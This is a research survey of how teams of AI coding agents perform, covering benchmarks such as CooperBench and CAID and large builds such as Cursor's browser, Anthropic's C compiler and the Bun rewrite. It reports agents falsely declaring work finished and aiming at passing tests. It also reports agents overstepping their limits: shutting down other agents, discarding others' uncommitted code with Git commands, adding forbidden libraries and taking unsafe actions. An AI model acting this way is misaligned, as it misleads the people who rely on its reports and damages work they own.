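In a small test of larger groups on 46 tasks, pairs of agents passed 68.6 per cent, groups of three 46.5 per cent and groups of four 30.0 per cent. If every extra agent adds another feature that has to work, some of that fall would occur even without coordination problems. If each feature independently worked 83 per cent of the time, the pass rates would be 69, 57 and 47 per cent. Groups of three and four did worse than that, which suggests that coordination problems also lowered the pass rate, although the tasks came from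 only three sets of features.

### A lead agent and shared notes

In May 2026 the project team reran the whole benchmark with a newer OpenAI model, listed as GPT-5.5. The table shows the main results from CooperBench (2026).

| Set-up | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member with a task list and shared notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

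In the third set-up, each agent still wrote one feature, but the lead also combined the two and tested the result. This team beat the single agent by about five points. It was the slowest of the three, because the lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member finished. The pairs that shared code through Git had nobody in charge of combining it. In about a third of these pairs, both agents pulled in each other's changes and handed in identical code, which could leave out one of the features.

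The newer model alone didn't close the original gap. On a subset of 50 tasks, CooperBench found that pairs that could only exchange messages passed 13, while a single agent passed 24, about the same proportional loss as with GPT-5. The full lead-and-member team passed 31. It passed 20 without the task list and 15 without the shared notes, where agents could see each other's code. Both reduced teams still had a named lead, but a lead also needs to see the work it is supposed to combine. These results agree with Destefanis and Aste's finding that naming a coordinator achieves little.

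Small differences on 50 tasks mean little, since the single agent passed 24 in one run and 27 in another. Removing a set of formal commands for requests and replies raised the team's total from 31 to 35, but CooperBench (2026) attributes the eight-point gain to the wording of the prompt. The team also won six to three in CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a follow-up on only ten pairs. The losses from removing the notes and the task list are much larger, so they are harder to dismiss.

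### From fixed roles to a dependency plan

Researchers had tried to organise teams of agents well before this. In MetaGPT (2023), agents with roles such as product manager, architect and engineer pass standard documents from one to the next. ChatDev, from the same year, takes a project through design, coding and testing in a series of conversations between pairs of agents. The Surgical Team Model is a later version of this idea. Fixed roles make clear what each agent should produce, but Pugachev (2025) observes in *CodeCRDT* that the stages run one after another and therefore save no time.

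*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* introduces CAID, a system that instead divides a project by its code. Like Cursor's system of planners and workers, CAID separates planning from coding.

1. The coordinator reads the project and draws up a dependency graph, which records which pieces need which others. A piece becomes available only after everything it depends on is finished and merged.
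2. It gets the project into a state where it can run, for example by adding empty versions of missing functions. It saves this as the common starting point for every worker.
3. It divides the work into at most as many groups as there are workers and keeps closely connected files together. Each worker receives a structured list of the files and functions it has to write, with an explanation of how they fit into the project.
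4. Each worker writes its part in its own Git worktree and runs the tests that concern the files it changed. It has to fix any failure before it submits.
5. The coordinator tries to merge the submission into the main copy. If there is a conflict, the worker that submitted the code fetches the latest main copy, resolves the conflict and submits again.
6. The coordinator updates the graph and either gives the worker another piece or leaves it idle.

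Workers learn about each other's work through the coordinator's instructions and the merged code rather than by chatting with one another, so this design avoids most of the conversations that went wrong in CooperBench.

The researchers tested CAID on two benchmarks. Commit0-Lite contains 16 Python libraries with missing functions, and the score is the share of tests that the finished library passes. PaperBench requires agents to write the code behind 20 research papers, and another model judges the results. CAID used four workers on the libraries and two on the papers. The last two columns compare CAID with a single agent.

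| Benchmark and model | One agent | CAID | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 2.3× | 4.3× |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 1.6× | 2.9× |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 1.2× | 2.4× |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.2× | 1.7× |

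### What CAID's gains cost

CAID scored higher but ran slower in every row. With Claude, four workers took longer than one agent on all 16 libraries. Across the three models, the team finished sooner in only four of 48 cases. On the library chardet, MiniMax's score rose from 3.5 to 31.7 per cent, but the run took 47 minutes instead of ten. With Claude, the score on chardet fell from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent and the run took almost twice as long.

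The team was slower partly because submissions are merged one at a time. It also did far more work. With Claude on the libraries, the team took 313 steps on average, while the single agent took 85. The team took 2.3 times as long to do 3.7 times as many steps, so working in parallel did let it complete steps at a faster rate, but not fast enough to finish the library sooner.

The paper's headline gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points are both for MiniMax; Claude gained about six points on each benchmark. The larger gain may be partly due to a time limit. On PaperBench, six of MiniMax's 20 single-agent runs ended within two seconds of one hour, and five of those scored zero. Seven of the team's runs lasted longer than an hour. If a limit cut off only the single agent, those runs exaggerate the benefit of using a team.

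The experiment didn't match compute either. The researchers tried doubling the single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps, which gained little and sometimes lowered the score. But Claude working alone on PaperBench took only 67 steps on average, so it mostly didn't use the extra steps. Tran and Kiela also saw single agents stop early. A better comparison would keep sending the single agent back to the failing tests until it had used as much compute as the team. Lyu and colleagues found that a single agent can match a team for the same money, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap in that comparison.

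The researchers recommend starting with a team rather than trying one agent first. In their data, running both and keeping the better result cost nearly as much as the two combined and scored little more than the team alone. But Claude working alone passed every test on three of the 16 libraries, so the team had nothing to improve on those and cost at least three times as much. A manager who can recognise such jobs beforehand would do better to give them to one agent.

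### Good and bad divisions

The coordinator's choices made a large difference in two runs with the same library, minitorch, and the same design. Many of minitorch's tests rely on a file called autodiff.py. The team passed 8.7 per cent of the tests in the run where the coordinator never assigned that file to anyone, and 34.3 per cent in the run where it did. A single agent passed 17.4 per cent, so the division of work decided whether the team did better or worse than one agent. The difference between the two runs is also four times the average gain with Claude, so any result from a single run should be treated with caution.

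The number of workers also affected the results. On Commit0-Lite, scores rose when the number of workers increased from two to four, but fell with eight. On PaperBench, using more than two workers improved scores very little, while time and cost kept rising.

On the simulation library simpy, a team of four workers passed 92.1 per cent of the tests, Claude working alone passed 77.9 per cent, and a team of eight passed only 44.3 per cent. In the team of four, no two workers worked in the same file at once. In the team of eight, the coordinator gave several workers different functions in one file, events.py, and their changes conflicted in the same part of the main copy.

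The eight workers didn't have to share a file, because CAID lets the coordinator leave workers idle. But the coordinator was also instructed to "maximize the utilization of the engineers" and allowed to split a large file by function. A coordinator with those instructions, eight workers and only a handful of separate files will look for something to give the remaining workers. This single run can't establish that eight workers are too many for simpy, but it does suggest that a manager should treat the number of available workers as a limit and choose how many to use based on the structure of the code.

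### Several agents in one document

CodeCRDT takes almost the opposite approach to CAID. All its agents edit one shared document and see each other's changes as they happen. The document uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a technique from collaborative text editing that combines simultaneous edits so that every copy ends up the same and no merging is needed afterwards.

First, one agent writes an outline of the program with placeholders for the missing parts. Up to five workers then claim placeholders. To claim one, a worker writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and looks again. The worker starts if its name is still there and tries a different placeholder if another worker's name has replaced it. This keeps identical agents from working on the same task, and it requires no coordinator.

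Pugachev ran 600 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of six small web programs went through the same process 50 times with workers taking turns and 50 times with workers running in parallel.

| Program | In turn | In parallel | Time | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
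| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

The three programs that took longer to write in parallel also contained much more code. Pugachev argues that coordination wasn't the main problem, since the parallel workers produced each character faster on five of the six programs. But a user would still wait longer for those three programs. The parallel version of the visualiser had almost three times as much code, yet an AI judge gave the two methods nearly equal overall quality scores, 56.5 and 56.0 out of 100. Workers that each add their own checks and optimisations may be duplicating effort.

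The trials show that the benefit of working in parallel varies a lot between tasks, but they don't establish why. In theory, programs whose parts depend on each other should benefit less. This seems to fit Pugachev's classification of the three slower programs as tightly connected and the three faster ones as loosely connected. However, he classified them after the runs, by inspecting the code that the agents had written. Later in the same paper, he treats the visualiser as a program with independent parts and the Markdown editor as a tightly connected one.

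The shared document also didn't prevent semantic errors. The software combined every edit successfully, but some programs declared the same thing twice or used mismatched types. Pugachev estimates that this happened in 5 to 10 per cent of runs, based on inspecting 60 of them. The paper also gives rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones, which can't average to 5 to 10 per cent, so the true rate is unclear.

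### Three groups of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) studied records of failed runs from several systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. Examples from CooperBench and CAID fit each group.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specification and design | The coordinator never assigns autodiff.py, or gives several workers parts of the same file |
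| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores a warning, leaves a question unanswered or breaks a promise |
| Verification | An agent's claim to have finished goes unchecked, or nobody runs the merged program |

The groups help a manager decide what to change. The manager should revise the plan if it omits an essential file, and improve communication if an agent doesn't answer a question, because improving one won't fix a problem with the other.

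Many failures belong in more than one group, though. The agent that promised two settings and delivered one broke a promise, which counts as misalignment. Its failure also counts as one of verification, because the missing setting caused an error as soon as the tests used it. Teaching agents to keep their promises may take new training methods, which Khatua and colleagues recommend. Where running the merged program would also work, a manager can do that today in a few seconds.

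Other failures produce no such error. If the tests don't cover an option's default value, a program with the wrong default will still run normally. Only an agreement on the value, or a test based on that agreement, will protect against this.

### Do more capable models cooperate better?

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that waiting for stronger models doesn't always fix such failures. They tested this with a game rather than a coding task. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each copy always has two tasks that need four pieces apiece. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can send a piece without penalty and keep a copy, and all are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

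A simple program that requests everything it needs and sends everything others request completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent of that number and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent, while the smaller and weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues made the software answer every request automatically. The o3 agents then reached 95 per cent, so they knew how to request information and complete tasks. When the software made the requests and the agents had to answer them, they reached only 15 per cent. The agents' notes contained bargaining language, such as a remark that one item would be "a great bargaining chip", although the game involved no bargaining. The method has a flaw, because automatic requests also cut o3-mini's score from 50 to 17 per cent, even though it had answered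 most requests in the ordinary game. Perhaps the number of requests overwhelmed it.

Several models produced more when told to follow three rules, which were to request everything they needed, send whatever others asked for and submit each task once it was complete. GPT-5 mini's output doubled, DeepSeek-R1's rose by 78 per cent and GPT-4.1 mini's by 64 per cent, while the two best performers gained 6 per cent or less. The rules mostly helped models that had done badly without them, including the otherwise capable o3, which gained 83 per cent. Paying a small bonus for each piece sent helped o3 more, almost tripling its output.

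The study tested only eight models, too few to show that ability and cooperation are unrelated. Newer evidence suggests that they are related. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), weaker models coordinated worse in cooperative games such as Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Newer models also merged far more of their changes in Anthropic's game-building experiment. Better models will probably remove some coordination failures, but a manager should test how a model behaves in a team instead of inferring it from the model's scores alone. Three lines of explicit instructions are also easy to try.

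### Which parts of the method have support

Giving each worker its own copy of the code has the most direct support. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* compared CAID with a version in which all workers shared one copy and the coordinator only told them not to interfere with each other's work. With Claude on the libraries, separate copies scored 59.1 per cent and the shared copy 56.1. On the research papers, separate copies scored 63.3 per cent and the shared copy 55.5, slightly below a single agent. The workers with a shared copy took slightly more steps, so extra work can't explain the advantage of separate copies.

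Agents don't always need to work in isolation, since teams that worked in a shared copy made steady gains in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*. CooperBench's original pairs worked in complete isolation and couldn't see the problems they were creating, so isolation alone isn't enough. It works in CAID because workers merge often and fetch the combined code before they continue.

There are good theoretical reasons to divide work by dependency, but less direct evidence that it helps. The minitorch and simpy runs are examples of good and bad divisions, but they were not chosen at random. A proper test would give the same four workers the same library many times, half the time with a dependency plan and half with files assigned arbitrarily. This would separate the value of the plan from the value of having a coordinator.

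CAID always tests work before merging it, so its main results can't show how much that testing contributes. A side experiment on eight libraries varied the amount of checking. The team passed 60.2 per cent of the tests when the coordinator reviewed the code in every round, 55.1 per cent when the workers only checked their own code, and 54.0 per cent when the instructions stressed speed. The coordinator's review took 64 per cent more time than self-checking.

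The simplest check, trying to start the exact version the team is about to hand in, may also be the most valuable. In 87 per cent of the failures of CooperBench's lead-and-member team, the tests never ran because the final changes didn't apply properly or stopped the program from loading, and this check would have revealed either problem.

The evidence for giving each interface an owner is mixed. CooperBench found conflicts in 81 per cent of the teams that declared ownership early and 71 per cent of those that didn't. Teams that explicitly divided the files also had slightly more conflicts than the rest. Agents may be more likely to declare ownership when they expect trouble, so these results don't show that ownership causes conflicts. The tasks also left little to divide, because both features in the typical pair needed changes to exactly the same files, and no pair used entirely separate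 ones.

On such tasks, giving one agent responsibility for the combined result helped, as long as that agent could see both parts. The invoice-rounding failure supports the same approach. A manager who assigns an interface to an agent should therefore give that agent both sides of the specification, access to both pieces of code and a test that runs them together.

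## Large software projects built by groups of agents

In 2026, Cursor, Anthropic and others had groups of 16 to about 2,000 agents write programs of 100,000 lines or more, which are far larger than the features in CooperBench. These builds show that groups of this size can produce a large program, and some of the builders describe earlier arrangements that failed. But hardly anyone has repeated such a build with fewer agents, so the builds don't show that a smaller group would have done worse. Most of the builders also work for companies that sell the models or tools they used.

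### From one agent to a tree of planners

Wilson Lin started FastRender, a web browser written in Rust, as a personal project in November 2025, and Cursor later made it official research. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that Lin chose a browser because browsers are complex but well specified, and because anyone can see how well one displays a page. Lin mainly wanted to study the system that ran the agents and never meant the browser to compete with Chrome.

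In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes starting with one agent. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then repeatedly told it to keep going, but it lost track of the work and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then had it work out which parts depended on which, and he manually started agents on the parts that could be done in parallel. The agents got more done, but the results were hardly better, because they couldn't exchange information or raise problems with the project as a whole. OpenAI's newer models did manage to build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. A complete browser would have taken one agent far too long, so Lin asked whether ten times the compute would produce ten times the useful work.

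In Lin's first team, described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, all agents had equal standing. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, an agent first had to take a lock, which stopped the others from changing the file until the agent released it. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without taking it. Lin reports that even when the locks worked, 20 agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Under Amdahl's law, 20 workers are only two to three times as fast as one when 30 to 47 per cent of the work is serial.

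Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and the system rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the browser still made little progress. No agent was responsible for the whole project, and each one chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts. Flat teams did much better later in 2026, when Zhan and colleagues ran up to 1,024 agents on a newer model, so the models of late 2025 may have been part of the problem.

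The next design gave agents different jobs. A planner set out the work, an executor took charge of it and handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems. But every cycle lasted as long as its slowest worker took, and the planner couldn't revise its plan when workers ran into something new.

Lin therefore combined the planner and executor in one agent that ran without cycles, and dropped the judge. That agent had to plan, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when to stop. It started to sleep at random, shut down other agents, write code itself and declare the job complete too early. Lin concluded that the agent had too many duties.

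The final design is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the entire request and writes no code. It can assign part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it writes one report on what it did, any changes from the plan and any concerns, and the system sends the report to the planner that set the task. The system enforces these roles, whereas the coordinators in Destefanis and Aste's experiment had little more than the title.

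Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked all finished work before it entered the shared code. Cursor removed the integrator because it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

### A constant rate of errors

When Cursor required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stop the whole system. Many workers left their own tasks to fix the same error and interfered with each other's changes. Cursor therefore let workers submit code with small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin writes that the error rate stayed small and constant, though he gives no figure. He recommends keeping a separate "green" branch, a copy of the code that an agent regularly cleans up before release. CAID requires workers to pass their tests before they merge, which may be practical only because it never had more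 than eight workers.

Besides the agents' roles, the machine's disk and the wording of prompts also limited the system. Hundreds of agents compiling the same large program at once overloaded the disk. A later run split the browser into many small packages so that each agent had less to compile, and the system worked several times as fast. Planners that Lin told to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, but they became much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100.

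At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running. Lin told Willison that each machine ran about 300 agents on one area of the browser, such as the rules for how pages look. The set-up was therefore closer to seven separate teams than to one large one. The longest run lasted about a week, and nobody could steer it once it had started.

Lin puts the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour. Willison counted nearly 30,000 commits in the whole project, which averages below 180 an hour over the week. Lin also says the design scales token throughput linearly, so twice as many agents process twice as many tokens. Agents doing useless work would do that too, unless they got in each other's way. Lin gives no measurement that would answer his question about ten times the useful work.

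### What outsiders found in the browser

Cursor published the browser's code in January 2026. A programmer who posts on Hacker News as embedding-shape ran the Rust compiler's checks on the last 100 commits and reported that all 100 failed. In a comment on Lin's post, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) adds that the project's automated checks were failing and that it had no build instructions.

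Those 100 failures are compatible with a small, constant error rate. If agents introduce new errors as fast as others fix the old ones, every version may be broken even though none has many errors. Anyone who downloads the program then gets one that doesn't work, which is why the green branch matters. Lin described that branch in February, after the complaints.

Cursor added instructions within days, and Willison got the browser running on his Mac. Pages were legible and looked mostly right, but a huge plus icon floated near the search button on Google's home page, and the browser drew the same closing quotation mark several times on his own site. In a demonstration for Willison, Lin loaded Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page, which were all usable but a little slow. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part of the browser.

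The agents had also added outside libraries to a browser that was meant to be written from scratch. One agent pulled in an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents writing a new one. Lin blames his instructions, which didn't specify which libraries were off limits. A later run with an explicit list corrected this.

Software Improvement Group scored FastRender's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability in *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), which puts it among the worst 5 per cent of systems the firm sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase with four stars. The architecture scored 2.1 because its components depend too heavily on each other. The firm sells the software that produced these scores, and it didn't test how well the browser displays pages. A browser engineer who had read some of the code replied to Lin (wilsonzlin)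 on Hacker News and called it a tangle of spaghetti with a page-drawing loop that ignored the web standards.

Software Improvement Group also cites an estimate that the project used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would cost several million dollars at list prices. Fortune (2026) judged that such swarms weren't ready for business use because of the bugs, the expense and the security risks. Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment, so these problems don't make it a failed product, but they do suggest that a company would get poor value for its money.

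### The missing comparison

A browser may not need thousands of agents. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that an outside programmer, apparently the same one who had tested the 100 commits, built one in three days by directing a single Codex agent. It had about 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1.6 million in Cursor's browser, and used no outside Rust libraries. It displayed Willison's site with everything in the right place except for one missing image. Willison had expected such a project to need an elaborate system of agents and millions of lines of code, but this result changed his mind.

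This isn't a proper control either, because a talented engineer steered the single agent throughout, while Cursor's agents ran unattended for days. Cursor's agents were also attempting much more, including a JavaScript engine, and nobody scored both browsers on the same set of pages. Still, the single agent did produce a basic page renderer, so Cursor's browser doesn't prove that building one takes a swarm.

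A controlled test would repeat the build with the same model and instructions but far fewer agents, for example 20 instead of 2,000, and compare the browsers. Without one, a successful build shows only that its scale is feasible. The earlier failures are easier to interpret. Cursor's logs recorded agents waiting for a lock, so even without a control it is clear that most of the 20 agents in that run were adding nothing. The later successes are harder to interpret because Lin changed the models and instructions at the same time as the roles. Companies also choose which builds to publish, so readers probably hear about few of the failures.

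Lin also reports a success with a single long-running agent, which made video rendering in a forthcoming product 25 times faster. Cursor had already merged that code for release when he wrote about it in January, whereas the browser was never meant for release, and a three-week conversion of Cursor's own code from one interface library to another still needed careful review.

### Old and new designs on the same database

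Cursor set tighter conditions in its July test, in which agents had to build a version of the SQLite database engine from its 835-page manual, without source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then checked the results with a hidden suite of database queries. After four hours, the versions built by its new agent system passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the suite, depending on the mix of models, while those built by the old system passed between 11 and 77 per cent. Every mix eventually reached 100 per cent under the new system.

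The difference was most extreme when Grok 4.5 filled all the roles. Lin gives these figures.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | roughly 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts over the run | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

The old system made seventy times as many commits, but most of them were agents undoing and redoing each other's work. Cursor stopped the run before it reached two hours. By then, 1,173 agents had changed the most contested file. Three of the 54 packages dealt with the database's query language, because planners that had no information about each other had each requested one.

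Lines of code were just as misleading. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, the old one with 64,305 lines and the new one with 9,908. Software Improvement Group estimated that Cursor's browser represents 110 person-years of work, but it based this on the volume of code, so the estimate could be too high by a similar factor.

According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, agents in Cursor's new system record design decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent settles merge conflicts, and workers flag overgrown files for another agent to split. Some reviewers see the worker's full history and others review the work without it. Cursor introduced all these changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. It also picked a task that the old system had struggled with, which favours the new one.

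The Decoder lists two more runs, Opus 4.8 "solo", which cost $5,153, and Fable 5 "solo", which cost $20,057. "Solo" most likely means that one model filled every role, because Lin refers to the Opus code as the swarm's output. The runs therefore probably don't provide the missing single-agent comparison. Cursor graded both only informally. Lin's conclusion that cheap workers can follow an expensive planner may well be right, but the cheap worker was Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

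### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run, in two weeks. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and 2 billion input tokens, which cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites.

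Carlini used no coordinator, and the agents couldn't message each other. Each agent ran in an endless loop, choosing a task, finishing it and starting again in a fresh session. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. After finishing the work, an agent merged the others' latest changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted the text file.

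Carlini's arrangement is close to the one that failed at Cursor with 20 agents. One likely reason it did better is that Cursor's agents all queued for a single file, whereas Carlini's conflicted only when they tried to take the same task. Carlini's agents also had plenty of separate tasks, because each could work on a different failing test. When nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

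Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and other feedback. He kept test output to a few lines to avoid filling the agents' context windows. Claude would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random sample of 1 or 10 per cent of them. He gave some agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler and writing documentation. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that new code had to pass.

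### How GCC made the work parallel again

The team of sixteen agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. The kernel's many files all have to work together, so the whole job amounted to a single test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so the team did no better than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine, but if it failed, the agent could compile more of them with GCC until it found the one at fault.

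Suppose that 10 files in 1,000 each trigger a different bug. Every agent that compiles all 1,000 with the new compiler faces the same ten bugs at once. An agent that compiles a random 50 instead has about a 40 per cent chance of hitting a bug, and when it does, it usually hits only one. If another agent with a different 50 also hits a bug, it will probably be a different one.

Carlini made it possible to divide the work by changing what an agent could test by itself, while the kernel and the number of agents stayed the same. This still missed some bugs, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and he needed another technique to find them.

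### What the compiler couldn't do

The code the compiler produces is too large for the 16-bit stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable. It fails to compile some projects, and the programs it does produce run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but fixes kept breaking other things, and he thinks the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Sixteen more agents would probably have run into the same limit.

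Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, called Claude's compiler a competent textbook implementation, of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. Chris Lattner built the C compiler Clang, and his company, Modular, sells software for running AI. He found signs that the agents had aimed at passing the tests rather than at general solutions, and doubted that the compiler would work well on code outside its test suites. He also found nothing new in it. Models learn from GCC and similar compilers during training, and in his view Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. Because of that training, a C compiler is easier for agents to build than its reputation suggests.

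Lattner also noticed that the first major commit already contained the compiler's basic architecture. If a single session produced that architecture, the 16 agents had one design to fill in, as Brooks recommended. Cursor's first simple browser, by contrast, had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser.

Carlini ran the same project with earlier models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't handle any large real-world program. He used the project as a benchmark to compare models, so it doesn't test whether 16 agents were better than four.

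### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Of these projects, the Bun rewrite is the best argument for using many agents. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the language Zig into Rust to get rid of a recurring class of memory errors (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The original had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to translate it. He works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

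Before any agent translated a file, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each data structure's memory had to last. After a trial run on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448.

About two minutes later, the agents were wrecking each other's work. They shared one copy of the code, and one agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, including everyone else's. Another agent restored those changes, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Sumner couldn't give each agent its own copy because the copies would have filled the disk. He banned those commands and any slow ones, but progress was still too slow for him. He ended up with four copies of the code and 16 agents working in each.

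Two reviewing agents checked each change before it was merged. They were told to assume the change was wrong and saw none of the reasoning behind it. Walden Yan similarly found that a reviewer worked best without the coding agent's history. The reviewing agents caught, for example, code that would have freed the same memory twice. When Sumner found a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions and had them redo the work instead of correcting it by hand.

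The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating Bun into Rust took about two days, and none of the translated code compiled at first. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours, and most of the remaining time went into getting the tests to pass. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices. The new version has been running inside Claude Code since 17 June, where it starts 10 per cent faster on Linux and few people have noticed any other difference.

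That is a far better outcome than a browser nobody uses, but the job was almost ideal for a large group. It was divided into 1,448 pieces, each with a working original to copy, and Bun's tests, which make a million checks, didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner moved to 64 agents because the work was too slow, which is informal evidence that using more agents helped, but he doesn't say how much faster it went afterwards.

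### Four engineers and an Android app

Four OpenAI engineers worked with a handful of agent sessions to build the Android version of the video app Sora between 8 October and 5 November 2025, according to *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025). They used about 5 billion tokens, and Codex wrote an estimated 85 per cent of the code. Employees had a version after 18 days. The public version reached the top of Google's app store on launch day, and 99.9 per cent of app sessions ran without a crash. OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora.

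The engineers also tried telling Codex to build the whole app from the existing iPhone version, but quickly gave up. The result technically worked, but the app was unpleasant to use and the code was unreliable. They then designed the architecture themselves and wrote the login system and a few typical features as examples. After that, they could ask Codex for a new screen in the same style as an existing one. Before any sizeable change, they had Codex explain how the current code worked, corrected its explanation and agreed on a plan.

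At the busiest times, several sessions ran in parallel, with one on video playback, another on search and a third on error handling. Patrick Hum and RJ Marsan write that "you can't simply add Codex sessions and expect linear speedups", citing Brooks's law. Each session produced proposals and finished code, and the engineers became the bottleneck because they had to make decisions, give feedback and combine the results. OpenAI earns money when people run more sessions, which makes this admission somewhat more credible.

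But their build also had no control. They never ran the project with eight engineers or with twice as many sessions, so the sublinear speed-up is their impression rather than a measurement. They also had a head start, because the existing iPhone app already defined most of what the Android app should do. Codex could read the iPhone app's code and write the equivalent in another language.

### Products with no original to copy

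The agents in all of these builds worked from an existing program or a ready-made specification, but a second team at OpenAI had neither. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which people wrote no code. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex for five months, and the agents produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 merged sets of changes. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product.

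Early progress was slow because the agents lacked tools and structure. The team then divided the product into fixed layers, specified which layers could use which others, and had software reject any code that broke the rules. Lopopolo says a company would normally put off such a strict architecture until it had hundreds of engineers. Agents also copied whatever they found in the code, including the bad parts. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote their standards into the project and had agents do the cleaning continuously.

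Like Cursor, the team let changes through with few obstacles and fixed mistakes later, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible where agents produce less. Output rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven, which is mild evidence against a strict reading of Brooks's law. He doesn't report how many agents ran at once, however.

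InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (November 2026) reported on ChatGPT's advertising product, another project in which people wrote no code. Brian Yang of OpenAI described several layers of tests and isolated environments for the agents. He acknowledged that agents had written sloppy code and taken unsafe actions, and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

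### Smaller and cheaper builds

At Google's developer conference in 2026, an engineer from Google DeepMind said that 93 agents had built a working operating system in 12 hours for less than $1,000, and then played the game Doom on it. The blog mejba.me gives the totals as 15,000 requests to the model and 2.6 billion tokens. Running the game shows that the system is more than an empty shell, but a stage demonstration by the company that sells the model doesn't show how well the system handles anything else.

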